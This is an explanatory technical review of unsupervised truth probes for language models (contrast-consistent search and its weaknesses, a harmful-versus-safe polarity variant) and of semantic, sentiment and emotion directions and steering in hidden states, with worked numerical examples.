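Most truth probes learn from statements already labelled true or false. This is a problem for questions nobody can answer yet, and for topics where the labellers share a misconception. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed fitting a linear probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Later work applied CCS to harmful and safe statements, where it is harder to tell what the probe has found.

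### The two terms of the loss

CCS starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?". It adds "Yes" to one copy of each question and "No" to another, and takes the hidden state at the last token of each. A linear probe turns these into two numbers between 0 and 1, p(Yes) and p(No), which are supposed to be the probabilities that each answer is right. Training minimises the average over all questions of

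[p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + min{p(Yes), p(No)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 meets this condition but is useless. The second term, the confidence loss, rules out that probe by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. The confidence loss would not be enough alone either, because a probe that always outputs 0 satisfies it perfectly.

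| p(Yes) | p(No) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

To answer a question, the trained probe averages p(Yes) and 1 − p(No), and a result above 0.5 counts as yes.

CCS was 71.2% accurate across ten datasets and five models, all of them now old. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate, and a logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put absurd answers in front of the questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. The hidden states seem to have kept knowledge that was missing from the false output, but a prefix with correct answers affected the output similarly, so the unusual prompt may have disrupted the model.

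### Why the "Yes" and "No" groups are centred separately

A probe can reach zero loss without any information about cats by outputting 1 when the text ends in "Yes" and 0 when it ends in "No". The two probabilities then add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, but the probe's prediction is "Yes" for every question.

Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average "Yes" hidden state from each "Yes" state, and the average "No" hidden state from each "No" state. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the second entry is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the right answer is "Yes" for half the questions, the two averages are (5, 0) and (−5, 0). Subtracting them sets the first entry to 0 and leaves the second unchanged. Subtracting the average of all the states, which is (0, 0), would change nothing.

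If the right answer were always yes, the averages would be (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and centring would remove truth as well. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on solutions to maths problems in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). As expected, CCS did much worse when every solution in the training data was correct. When every solution was incorrect, it did at least as well as on balanced data. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

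Unbalanced data are normal in safety work because most of the inputs to a monitor are harmless. Canavan and colleagues also trained probes on sequences of computer commands, 99% or 100% of which were safe. None of the label-free methods separated malicious sequences from safe ones with an AUROC above 0.75.

### The arbitrary sign

Reversing a CCS probe, so that 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9, leaves its loss unchanged. Training therefore can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities on the test set and reported the higher accuracy. Choosing between them this way requires labels, but it can't explain their results, because with 400 test questions it would raise the average accuracy of random guessing only to about 52%.

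They also suggest a way to find the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one should be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" gives a false statement, so the side where the probe puts the joint statement is the false side. This works only if the model can evaluate the joint statement and the probe's sides really are true and false.

### Any feature of the questions can satisfy the loss

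Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can bring the loss to zero without tracking truth. It can instead track any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has more than ten words. Such a probe would output 1 after "Yes" and 0 after "No" for long questions, and the reverse for short ones, so its answer would depend only on the question's length.

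The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can do this. A weighted sum of one direction for length and another for "Yes" can't produce the reversal, so the probe can succeed only if the model has already combined the two. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how such combinations can mislead CCS. Their example is an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, who asked a model whether film reviews were positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt.

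Suppose along some direction, the gap between the "positive" and "negative" versions of a review is 6 when the prompt ends in "Banana" and 4 when it ends in "Shed". Centring removes the average gap of 5 and leaves gaps of 1 and −1. The two versions of every review now lie on opposite sides of zero, as CCS requires, but which side each falls on depends on the random word.

Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 CCS probes on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, differing only in their random starting weights. When an extra word was added to the reviews, the probes' average accuracy on sentiment dropped to chance, and many of them identified the added word perfectly instead. In a second experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might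 only have detected whether Alice's word matched the one at the end of the prompt.

A third experiment made the opinion less explicit, using a prompt in which Alice always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, while most still classified other topics correctly. Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency rules to fail in the same way, because a simulated character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

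### Repairs and a better account of what CCS finds

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distracting features before fitting the probe. They average the two hidden states in each pair, cluster these averages, and centre the "Yes" and "No" states separately within each cluster. In the example, the "Banana" and "Shed" reviews fall in different clusters, so centring removes the gaps of 6 and 4. The difference between true and false should remain, because each pair contains one true and one false version and the difference cancels in the average used for clustering.

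In Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS on reviews with random words from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained with labels. Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's opinion misled CCS less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and they couldn't reproduce the result about companies in three other models. But clustering didn't make CCS less sensitive to the prompt. On statements that included common misconceptions, CCS scored 0.65 with a plain prompt and 0.76 with one that introduced a careful professor, and these scores were almost the same without clustering.

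*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) explains why CCS tends to find prominent features. Schouten and Bloem removed each term of the loss in turn, using Llama-2-7B and five datasets on which CCS works well. Without the consistency term, average accuracy fell by at most 6 percentage points on any dataset. Without the confidence term, it fell from 87–100% to 60–70%. Accuracy didn't recover when they used other means to rule out the useless solution in which every probability is 0.5, so the confidence term must do more than exclude that solution. They show that it also favours directions along which the hidden states vary a lot, because those can push probabilities close to 0 or 1.

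They replace the loss with a simpler objective. Write h⁺ and h⁻ for the centred hidden states of a pair. One version of their method looks for the w of length 1 that makes

Σ (w · h⁺)(w · h⁻)

as negative as possible. Each product is negative when the two states lie on opposite sides of zero, and more negative the further out they are. A standard matrix calculation solves this exactly, without random starting weights, and also returns the second-best direction, the third-best and so on. Where CCS gave reliable results, this method matched them.

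The extra directions were useful on COPA, a dataset in which the model chooses the more likely cause or effect of an event. The top-ranked direction was only 53% accurate. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the highest and lowest projections and found that it separated unpleasant choices, such as "His guests went hungry", from pleasant ones, such as "His guests were gracious". The second direction was 70% accurate. COPA is meant to test common sense, but valence was the stronger contrast in the model's hidden states.

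Canavan and colleagues found the same problem in more realistic data. When the prompt was about whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods they tested sorted the statements by political leaning instead. When it was about whether comments were sexually explicit, most methods sorted them by toxicity at least as well as by explicitness.

### Four inputs for each pair of statements

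Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to pairs of statements, one harmful and one safe. They call their method Polarity-Aware CCS, though it contrasts harmful with safe statements rather than affirmative with negated ones. The method trains the probe with the ordinary CCS loss and adds two measures of how the probe scores each pair.

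A mild example of a pair is "Left-handed people are clumsy" and "Left-handed people are not clumsy". Adding "Yes" or "No" to each statement gives four inputs, and the probe gives each one a score:

- a: safe statement + "Yes"
- b: safe statement + "No"
- c: harmful statement + "Yes"
- d: harmful statement + "No"

Accepting the safe statement should have much the same effect as rejecting the harmful one, so a should be close to d, and b close to c. The first measure, Polar Consistency (PC), is

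PC = ½[(a − d)² + (b − c)²] × sign(a − c) × sign(d − b)

The sign function is 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative ones and 0 for zero. PC is close to zero when the scores match as they should. It is negative when the probe gives the safe statement the higher score after one of the added words and the harmful statement the higher score after the other.

The Contradiction Index (CI) is

CI = ac + bd

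If b = 1 − a and d = 1 − c, and we treat the two statements as independent, this is the probability of accepting both or rejecting both. A lower value is better.

Sadiekh and colleagues illustrate the measures with four made-up sets of scores:

| | Safe-aligned | Harm-aligned | Inverted | Without polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0 |
| b | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| c | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
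| d | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| PC | 0.001 | 0.003 | −0.21 | 0.18 |
| CI | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.13 |

In the safe-aligned case, a − d is 0.03 and b − c is −0.03, so the bracket is 0.0018 and half of it is 0.0009. Both signs are positive, so PC is 0.0009, which rounds to 0.001. CI is 0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89 = 0.17. The other three cases also agree with the formulas.

The formula for PC in the preprint, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), has a misprint in its second sign term, sign(d − d), which is always zero and would make PC zero for every pair. The conference version has sign(d − b), which reproduces the PC of all four cases.

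### What the two measures can and can't distinguish

A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a PC of 0 and a CI of 0.5. So a PC near zero can mean either that the probe separates the statements perfectly or that it has learned nothing. Sadiekh and colleagues introduced CI partly for this reason, and warn against relying on a single measure.

Negative values of PC don't have the meaning they suggest either. If a probe satisfies the consistency term exactly, then b = 1 − a and d = 1 − c, and the formula simplifies to

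PC = (a + c − 1)²

PC can't be negative when each statement's two scores add up to 1, which is what the probe is trained to achieve. Sadiekh and colleagues write that accepting both statements leads to a negative PC, but the scores (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2) accept both and give 0.49. Their inverted example is negative only because the harmful statement's two scores, 0.84 and 0.46, add up to 1.30. A negative PC therefore shows that the probe has not met its training objective, which may mean only that the training went badly.

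A low CI doesn't guarantee a good separation. The case without polarity has the lowest CI in the table, 0.13, because all its products are small.

Both measures also stay the same if we swap the safe and harmful statements of a pair. Suppose a probe accepts whichever statement contains "not", and that this is the safe statement in half the pairs and the harmful one in the other half. The probe would separate harmful from safe statements with only 50% accuracy, but PC could still be close to zero and CI low throughout. So we also need to report accuracy, which requires labels.

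### Results in 16 models

The main experiments used two datasets. The "mixed" dataset has 622 pairs, some of which use negation while others express opposing views in different words. The "not" dataset has 625 pairs. The word "not" appears in 53% of its harmful statements and 48% of its safe ones, so the word alone hardly predicts the label.

Sadiekh and colleagues say that they built the "not" pairs strictly by negation, but the preprint's appendix includes the pair "Men should not show vulnerability" and "Men can show vulnerability and be respected". The added word "respected" could help a probe that responds to positive words. A classifier trained only on the text would show how much of the accuracy comes from such words.

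The researchers fitted CCS probes at every layer of 16 models. The seven large ones were versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The nine small ones included GPT-2 and several relatives of BERT. The probes reached an accuracy of at least 0.75 in 28% of the large models' layers but only 1.6% of the small models'. With a threshold of 0.625, the shares were about 52% and 19%.

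The difference is clear, but size may not be the only cause, since the small models are also older and many have a different architecture. Even in the large models, most layers did not reach 0.75, so the contrast between harmful and safe statements was generally not the strongest one that CCS found.

In the large-model layers that reached 0.75, the median PC was 0.055 and the median CI was 0.410. That CI is closer to the 0.5 of a stuck probe than to the 0.17 of the safe-aligned example. If the scores for the safe and harmful statements added up to exactly 1, a CI of 0.41 would mean scores of about 0.71 and 0.29. The accuracy of these probes shows that they were informative, but they were much less confident than the probe in the made-up example.

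### Replacing "not" with "ttt"

To check whether the measures depend on the meaning of "not", Sadiekh and colleagues replaced it everywhere with the meaningless string "ttt", as in "Left-handed people are ttt clumsy", and kept the original labels. In the large models, PC worsened by an average of 0.274 and CI by 0.322. Between the "mixed" and "not" datasets, PC differed by only 0.030 and CI by 0.073.

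Like a control task, replacing "not" with "ttt" tests for a particular shortcut. A probe that only detected an extra word in the middle of the sentence could have used "ttt" just as well as "not", so the large change is good evidence against that explanation. The change probably occurred because "are clumsy" and "are ttt clumsy" don't express opposite views, so the model represents them more similarly.

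The test doesn't show which property the probe detects, because "not" reverses several at once. It turns a true statement into a false one, usually a harmful one into a safe one, and an insult into something closer to a compliment. A probe for any of these properties would become less accurate when "not" was removed.

Some of the change may also come from the strangeness of "ttt". The preprint's appendix reports results for other replacements, including "moo", "432" and "////". In models that had separated the original statements reasonably well, every replacement lowered accuracy and made PC and CI vary more between layers. The effect varied by string and was largest for "////". Replacing "not" with an ordinary word that doesn't negate, as in "Left-handed people are often clumsy", would give a cleaner comparison.

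### Can we tell "safe-aligned" from "harm-aligned"?

In a talk about the work, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in LMs*, Agarwal says the layers with good separation give high confidence to safe prompts and low confidence to harmful ones. CCS can't establish this, because its sign is arbitrary. Reversing the probe turns the safe-aligned scores (0.92, 0.08, 0.11, 0.89) into harm-aligned ones (0.08, 0.92, 0.89, 0.11) without changing its loss, PC (0.001) or CI (0.17).

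If the researcher uses labels to choose the sign, the safe statements score high because the researcher decided that they should. The result would still show that the layer separates the two kinds of statement, but not that the model favours the safe ones.

Joining statements with "and" also doesn't show whether the model treats harmful statements as false or the direction simply represents harmfulness. A safe statement joined to a harmful one makes a harmful statement, so the joint statement could fall on the harmful side in either case.

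A more informative test would apply the same probe to simple factual statements. If "Paris is in France" fell on the same side as the safe statements, and "Paris is in Japan" on the same side as the harmful ones, "safe-aligned" would at least mean that the model represents safe statements similarly to true ones. The test would need to include negated statements, because a probe can follow the polarity-sensitive truth direction instead of the general one.

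### Do the scores show beliefs?

Sadiekh and colleagues interpret the scores as the model's internal beliefs. A direction for valence could produce the same scores, because accepting a kind statement and rejecting an insult are both positive. A direction for what an assistant is expected to approve of could also produce them. COPA shows that valence can dominate even when researchers want to study something else. Harmful and safe statements usually differ in valence much more than the choices in COPA do.

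They also found that fine-tuned models, many of them trained to follow instructions or detect hate speech, had higher accuracy and lower PC and CI, which they interpret as a sign of more coherent beliefs. But such training teaches models to recognise and reject harmful statements, which could make disapproval easier to read from the hidden states without changing what the model represents as true.

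Many of the statements are also partly about values, so it is unclear what it would mean for a model to believe they are true. Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods on a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, using Llama-3.1-70B. Ideally, the maths solutions would get scores near the extremes and the opinions would get scores in the middle. But the maths solutions accounted for less than 60% of the variance in the scores, and 50% would mean that the scores for opinions varied just as much. A score near either extreme is therefore weak evidence that the model treats a statement as a matter of fact.

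The probe may detect something other than harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues studied probes that detect malicious requests but had performed poorly on new kinds of data. Controlled experiments confirmed their suspicion that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of harmful meaning. These probes were not trained with CCS, which has even less information about which contrast the researcher wants.

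Statements whose truth, safety and valence do not all align would help to separate these explanations. "Bleach is safe to drink" is false and harmful but sounds reassuring, while "Bleach is poisonous" is true and useful but sounds unpleasant. A probe for valence would score the first higher, and a probe for truth or safety would score the second higher. "Everybody sings beautifully" is kind, harmless and false, so a probe for truth should classify it as false, but a probe for harmfulness should not classify it as harmful.

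## Scales between opposites: word meaning, sentiment and emotion

Label-free probes sometimes detect valence when researchers are looking for something else. Similarly, in Osgood's experiments in the 1950s, people's ratings of words on many different scales depended largely on whether they thought the thing named was good or bad. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in the hidden states of language models.

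### The semantic differential

*The Measurement of Meaning* (Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum, 1957) describes a method called the semantic differential. Participants rate a concept, such as "lady", on a seven-point scale between two opposites, such as rough and smooth. The positions run from "extremely" at each end through "quite" and "slightly" to the middle, which means neither or both equally. If someone rates a concept on 50 scales, the answers are the coordinates of a point in a 50-dimensional space. Osgood took the point's direction from the origin as the quality of the meaning and its distance as the intensity, which is close to how researchers now think about hidden states.

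In the first large study, 100 students rated 20 concepts, including "boulder", "tornado" and "mother", on 50 scales. Many scales were partly redundant. For example, students who called something kind usually called it pleasant too. Osgood used factor analysis, a relative of PCA, to find a few dimensions that could account for these correlations. The first was evaluation, which covered scales as different as good–bad, clean–dirty and fragrant–foul. The other two main dimensions were potency (strong–weak) and activity (active–passive).

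Evaluation may have come first partly because of how Osgood chose the scales. About 200 students heard 40 nouns and wrote down the first adjective that came to mind for each. "Good" and "bad" came up more than twice as often as any other adjective, and nearly half of the 50 most common adjectives were evaluative. Osgood recognised this problem, so he took the scales for a later study from Roget's Thesaurus, but the same main dimensions appeared.

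The three dimensions don't appear for every set of concepts. *Passive victim*, a study of labels for women who had been raped, used 15 scales and found a single dimension that mixed all three. This dimension explained about 45% of the variance in both an English and a German sample. The labels all referred to the same kind of person, so they probably differed in fewer ways than concepts such as *lady* and *boulder* do.

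### Building an axis from antonyms

A semantic axis is the equivalent of one of Osgood's scales inside a model. To build it, researchers take several pairs of antonyms, subtract the vector of the negative word from that of the positive one, and average the differences:

axis = (1/n) Σ (positive word − negative word)

Suppose hidden states have two entries, with "kind" at (3, 2), "cruel" at (−1, 0), "gentle" at (2, 0) and "brutal" at (−2, 2). Subtracting "cruel" from "kind" and "brutal" from "gentle" gives (4, 2) and (4, −2), which average to the axis (4, 0). The second entry cancels because it does not differ consistently between the two words of each pair. If "nurse" is at (2, 1), its projection on this axis is 2, towards the kind end. A word at (−3, 1) would be towards the cruel end.

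Averaging removes only the differences that vary from pair to pair. If most of the negative words began with "un", as in free–unfree and equal–unequal, the axis would partly represent that prefix. Two axes with this problem would point in similar directions even if their meanings were unrelated.

### 360 words on 32 scales

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) compared semantic axes with a modern version of Osgood's survey. The survey's 1,750 respondents, who were roughly representative of the US population, rated 360 words. An average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. The words and 20 of the scales came from a 1958 study. The survey added 16 scales, many for social attributes such as equal–unequal, and Kozlowski and Boutyline dropped four that were too similar to others, which left 32.

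They put each word into four short prompts, such as "Tell me about army", and averaged the hidden states over all tokens and then over the four prompts. To build the axes, they did the same for ten antonym pairs per scale. They used layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, about 30% and 50% of the way through the models. Preliminary tests had shown clear semantic structure at these depths, so results from other layers might match the survey less closely.

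For every scale, the words' projections on the axis correlated with the average human ratings. The correlations ranged from above 0.3 to above 0.8, so the axes accounted for about a tenth to two thirds of the variation in the ratings. The 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 70-billion-parameter one.

Kozlowski and Boutyline then tested whether the model's axes are related to each other in the same way as the human scales. They correlated the words' projections on each pair of axes, but two axes can correlate just because of the word list, for example if all the soft things on it happen to be kind. They therefore also measured the cosine similarity between the axes, which doesn't depend on the 360 words. With both methods, pairs of scales that were more similar in the model tended to correlate more in the survey.

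Finally, they used PCA to see how many dimensions the 32 axes share. The first three components explained a majority of the variance in the survey and over 70% of the variance in the words' projections. For the raw axes, they explained over 45% in the small model, where each axis has 3,072 entries, and over 33% in the large one, where each has 8,192. If the 32 axes were at right angles and equally long, three components would explain 3/32 of the variance, or 9.4%.

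That baseline is easy to beat. Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so even axes built from randomly paired words would probably share much of their variance. But random pairing would not explain why the similarities between axes follow the survey.

The model's three dimensions only partly match Osgood's. The first component was close to evaluation in both the survey and the models, but the second and third didn't match individually and matched well only after canonical correlation analysis, which can rotate both spaces before comparing them. This mismatch matters less because PCA can return almost any mixture of two components that explain similar amounts of variance, and Osgood also rotated the dimensions before naming them. The result supports a three-dimensional space common to people and models, but not separate directions for potency and activity in the models.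 Kozlowski and Boutyline got similar results with Qwen3 1.7B and 32B.

### How much is already in the word vectors?

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, had already run a similar comparison on the token vectors that a model looks up before its first layer. For 301 of the words and 28 scales, correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 in Gemma 3 models. The first three components explained 40% to 55% of the variance in the projections. The second component ran from words like "plain" to words like "spicy", so the researchers called it vibrancy rather than potency.

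Much of the agreement with people therefore exists before the model has processed any context. The two studies used different models, words and scales, so we can't infer how much the layers add from the difference between a maximum of 0.7 and one above 0.8. Measuring that would require running the same words through one model and comparing the table with every layer.

Kozlowski and colleagues also tried a transformation from Park and colleagues' work on the linear representation hypothesis. The transformation is meant to put concepts that can vary independently at right angles, but it lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues attribute the drop to losing the overlap between axes, which they consider part of the meaning because people also tend to think of soft things as kind. Park and colleagues developed the transformation for the vectors at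 the end of the model, though, so its poor performance on the input vectors does not directly test their theory.

### Steering one scale moves others

If two axes overlap, moving a word along one also moves it along the other. Let f and g be axes of length 1. Adding αf to a hidden state h changes its projection on g to

(h + αf) · g = h · g + α cos(f, g)

Suppose the axis from hard to soft is (3, 4) in the two-dimensional example. Its cosine similarity with the kindness axis, (4, 0), is 0.6. Moving "nurse" five units towards soft takes it from (2, 1) to (5, 5), so it also moves 5 × 0.6 = 3 units towards kind.

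The formula applies only at the layer where we add the vector, so we need an experiment to see whether the model's answers shift in the same way. Kozlowski and Boutyline asked the models which of two antonyms they associated more with a word such as "piano", and began the models' reply with "I find piano to be more". They compared the probabilities of the two antonyms, then repeated the question while steering along a different axis. In their illustration, steering "piano" towards "beautiful" makes the model more likely to call it soft.

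They added the steering vector, a third as long as the hidden state, only at the two places where the word appeared. They did not change the final token, from which the model predicts its answer, so steering could affect the answer only through attention. They tested all 360 words with every combination of two different axes, in both directions, which gave about 714,000 steered answers per model.

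The spillover depended strongly on the cosine similarity between the axes. Steering along one axis changed ratings most on closely aligned axes, had little effect on axes at right angles to it, and lowered ratings on axes pointing the opposite way. Damage from an oversized vector would not follow this pattern, so the pattern serves as a rough control for such damage. In the earlier study, which changed the input vectors instead, spillover between the most closely aligned axes averaged about 10 percentage points in the smallest Gemma model.

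One could reduce spillover by removing the part of a steering vector that lies along the other axes. But if Kozlowski and colleagues are right that the overlap carries meaning, the resulting vector may no longer represent "beautiful" as people understand it.

### Why the larger model moved less

The effects in the 70-billion-parameter model were about ten times smaller, even on the scale that the researchers were steering. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the larger model is generally more resistant to steering. The small spillover therefore doesn't mean that the larger model keeps its scales more separate.

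The experiment's design may explain part of the difference. Steering was applied 30% of the way through the small model and 50% of the way through the large one. By then, attention may already have copied the meaning of "piano" to later tokens, which the steering did not change.

They also measured the effects in percentage points, which makes a change look small when the model is already confident. Doubling the odds of an answer raises its probability from 50% to 67%, but only from 99% to 99.5%. Kozlowski and Boutyline noticed this problem in Qwen3 1.7B, where many spillovers were close to zero in percentage points but not in log-odds. If the 70-billion-parameter Llama gives more one-sided answers than the small one, the same problem would make it look harder to steer than it is.

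### A direction for sentiment

The best-known semantic axis in language models runs from negative to positive sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that a single direction captured most of the sentiment in a range of models and tasks. They also tested whether the models used this direction, which many probing studies at the time did not do.

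One test used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Ablating the direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy. For example, a model with 90% accuracy on a balanced set would have dropped to about 60%. The model therefore depended heavily on this direction, although the remaining accuracy suggests it also had other information about sentiment.

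Ablating the direction only at commas removed 36% of the above-chance accuracy, nearly half of the total effect. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have collected the sentiment of the surrounding text there. Tigges and colleagues call this summarisation and also found it at names. Summarisation may help explain why probes for other properties, such as truth, often work well at a final full stop. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* also identifies a small set of attention heads and neurons that produce or use the direction.

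### Maps of valence and arousal

A single sentiment direction can't separate anger from sadness, so emotion maps usually include arousal, the intensity of a feeling, as a second dimension. *Affective norms for 1,586 polish words (ANPW)* traces valence, arousal and a third dimension, dominance, back to Osgood's work. Researchers have since collected human ratings on these dimensions for tens of thousands of words, so a model's emotion map can be checked against them.

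Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for valence and arousal in Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, they averaged the last-token hidden states and subtracted the average for neutral comments to get an emotion vector. They asked the model to rate the names of the 27 emotions for valence and arousal. They then ran PCA on the emotion vectors and used regression to find the combinations of components that best predicted the two sets of ratings.

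In Llama, the positions on the resulting axes correlated with the model's own ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. But the regression fitted the axes to those ratings, and there were only 27 emotions. An ordinary regression with ten components would typically reach a correlation of about 0.6 even if the ratings were random. The evidence for valence is more convincing because the first component, which PCA found without using any ratings, reached 0.89 on its own. No single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal.

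A harder test used human ratings of 44,728 words. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, even at the best layers, so the arousal axis accounted for about 5% of the variation in the ratings. Sun and colleagues argue that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word can't provide. But the raters were also judging single words, so the axis may instead have transferred badly from whole Reddit comments to isolated words.

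Sun and colleagues also report that the emotions form a circle, as in a well-known psychological model in which joy is opposite sadness and excitement is opposite calm. To measure this, they divided the average distance from the circle's centre by the standard deviation of the distances, and got 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. Points scattered evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.83. Llama's emotions therefore look somewhat like a ring, but the score for Qwen3-14B is not evidence for a ring over a disc.

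### A circle or a V?

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used the same collection of comments and found a V shape, with neutral at the bottom, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. This shape has become popular in psychology because strong feelings, good or bad, tend to be more arousing than weak ones.

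They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in each comment and kept only the hidden states from correct answers, which made up less than a fifth of the total. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart and used its accuracy as the distance between them. They drew a map from these distances and compared it with human ratings of the emotion words. To see how well a map would match the ratings by chance, they shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times.

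The match was statistically significant in 36 of 42 layers in Gemma and 17 of 32 in Mistral. Chance alone would produce about two significant layers in each. Neighbouring layers are similar, so these results are far from independent, but Choi and Weber also found significant matches in 34 of the 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

The two-dimensional map still leaves out most of the differences between the emotions. In Gemma, the participation ratio was about 17, close to the maximum of 19 for 20 emotions. The ratio may be high partly because of how distance was measured. The classifiers were over 90% accurate on average, so most pairs of emotions were about equally far apart, and 20 points at equal distances need 19 dimensions.

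The main difference between the circle and the V is that only the circle has room, in its lower half, for calm feelings that are clearly pleasant or unpleasant. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) provides some evidence for the circle. It describes a PCA of vectors for 171 emotions in a Gemma model without instruction tuning. Warm, calm feelings such as "loving" and "hopeful" were at the lower right, and low moods such as "depressed" and "sullen" were at the lower left. But "tormented" was also at the lower left, and torment is not calm, so the vertical axis may not be purely arousal.

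The steering results were closer to the V. Sun and colleagues steered the models in 12 directions on the valence–arousal plane while they answered 130 neutral prompts, then had a separate model rate the responses on scales from 1 to 5. Steering towards positive valence raised valence by up to 0.75, and steering towards negative valence lowered it by up to 0.73. But arousal rose in both cases, by 0.49 and 0.22 respectively. Steering directly towards higher arousal raised it by only 0.50.

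Sun and colleagues had made the two axes perpendicular, so the spillover formula predicts that steering valence won't affect arousal. Even if the axes overlapped, steering valence in opposite directions would change arousal in opposite directions, so overlap can't explain the result. A more likely explanation is that very positive or very negative text is also more arousing. The cosine similarity between two axes can therefore predict some side effects of steering, but not all.

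### Do emotion directions agree across settings?

Earlier studies had conflicting results about whether emotions are easiest to read in early or middle layers. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, suspected that the conflict came from differences in the studies' prompts and datasets. They trained probes for up to six emotions on tweets, dialogues, descriptions of events and texts written by a language model.

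The prompt had a large effect on probe accuracy. For tweets in Llama-3.1-8B, without an instruction in the prompt, accuracy peaked at 57% in the early layers and then declined slightly. With an instruction to identify the emotion, it kept rising and reached 81% in the late layers. Maheswaran and Desarkar explain that the model keeps information about the emotion when that information is needed to predict the next token, and may otherwise replace it. But a longer version of the same instruction left accuracy at 56% in the last layer, so asking for the emotion was not enough by itself.

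They also computed a direction for each emotion from pairs of texts in which only one expressed that emotion, and compared the directions from different datasets. The directions were similar in the later layers, especially for happiness and anger. In the early layers they were much less similar, and in Gemma-2-9B some pointed opposite ways.

Maheswaran and Desarkar tested whether the directions were interchangeable by applying those from the model-written texts to the other datasets. They counted how often the text with the emotion had a higher projection than the text without it, so guessing would score 50%. In Llama, the transferred directions scored between 76% and 86% on tweets, compared with 68% to 87% for directions from the tweets themselves. On descriptions of events, both kinds scored between about 85% and 97%. These scores are somewhat optimistic because they are the best over all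 layers, but the transferred directions clearly did almost as well as each dataset's own.

Studies have shown this consistency only in models with up to 9 billion parameters and for a few basic emotions. Reading an emotion from a text is much easier than working out what someone would feel in a complicated situation. On a test with six possible emotions per scenario, Llama-3.1-8B chose the right one only 27% of the time without written reasoning and 43% with it.

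### Extremes are easier than fine distinctions

A probe that perfectly separates the two ends of a scale may work poorly on the words in between. *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) tested this on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of several sizes, using human ratings of how concrete or abstract words are. Probes separated very concrete words from very abstract ones with high accuracy, even in shallow layers.

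Accuracy was lower on finer distinctions. Those in the middle of the scale were the easiest, those among concrete words were harder, and those among abstract words were the hardest. This order was the same across the models. Accuracy rose quickly in the early layers, peaked in the middle ones and then declined.

One possible explanation is that equal steps in the human ratings do not correspond to equal steps in the hidden states. Suppose words rated 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, from abstract to concrete, have average projections of −2.0, −1.8, −0.5, 1.2 and 1.6. The ends are 3.6 apart, so a probe can easily separate them. Words rated 3 and 4 are 1.7 apart, but words rated 1 and 2 are only 0.2 apart, a gap that variation between individual words could easily hide.

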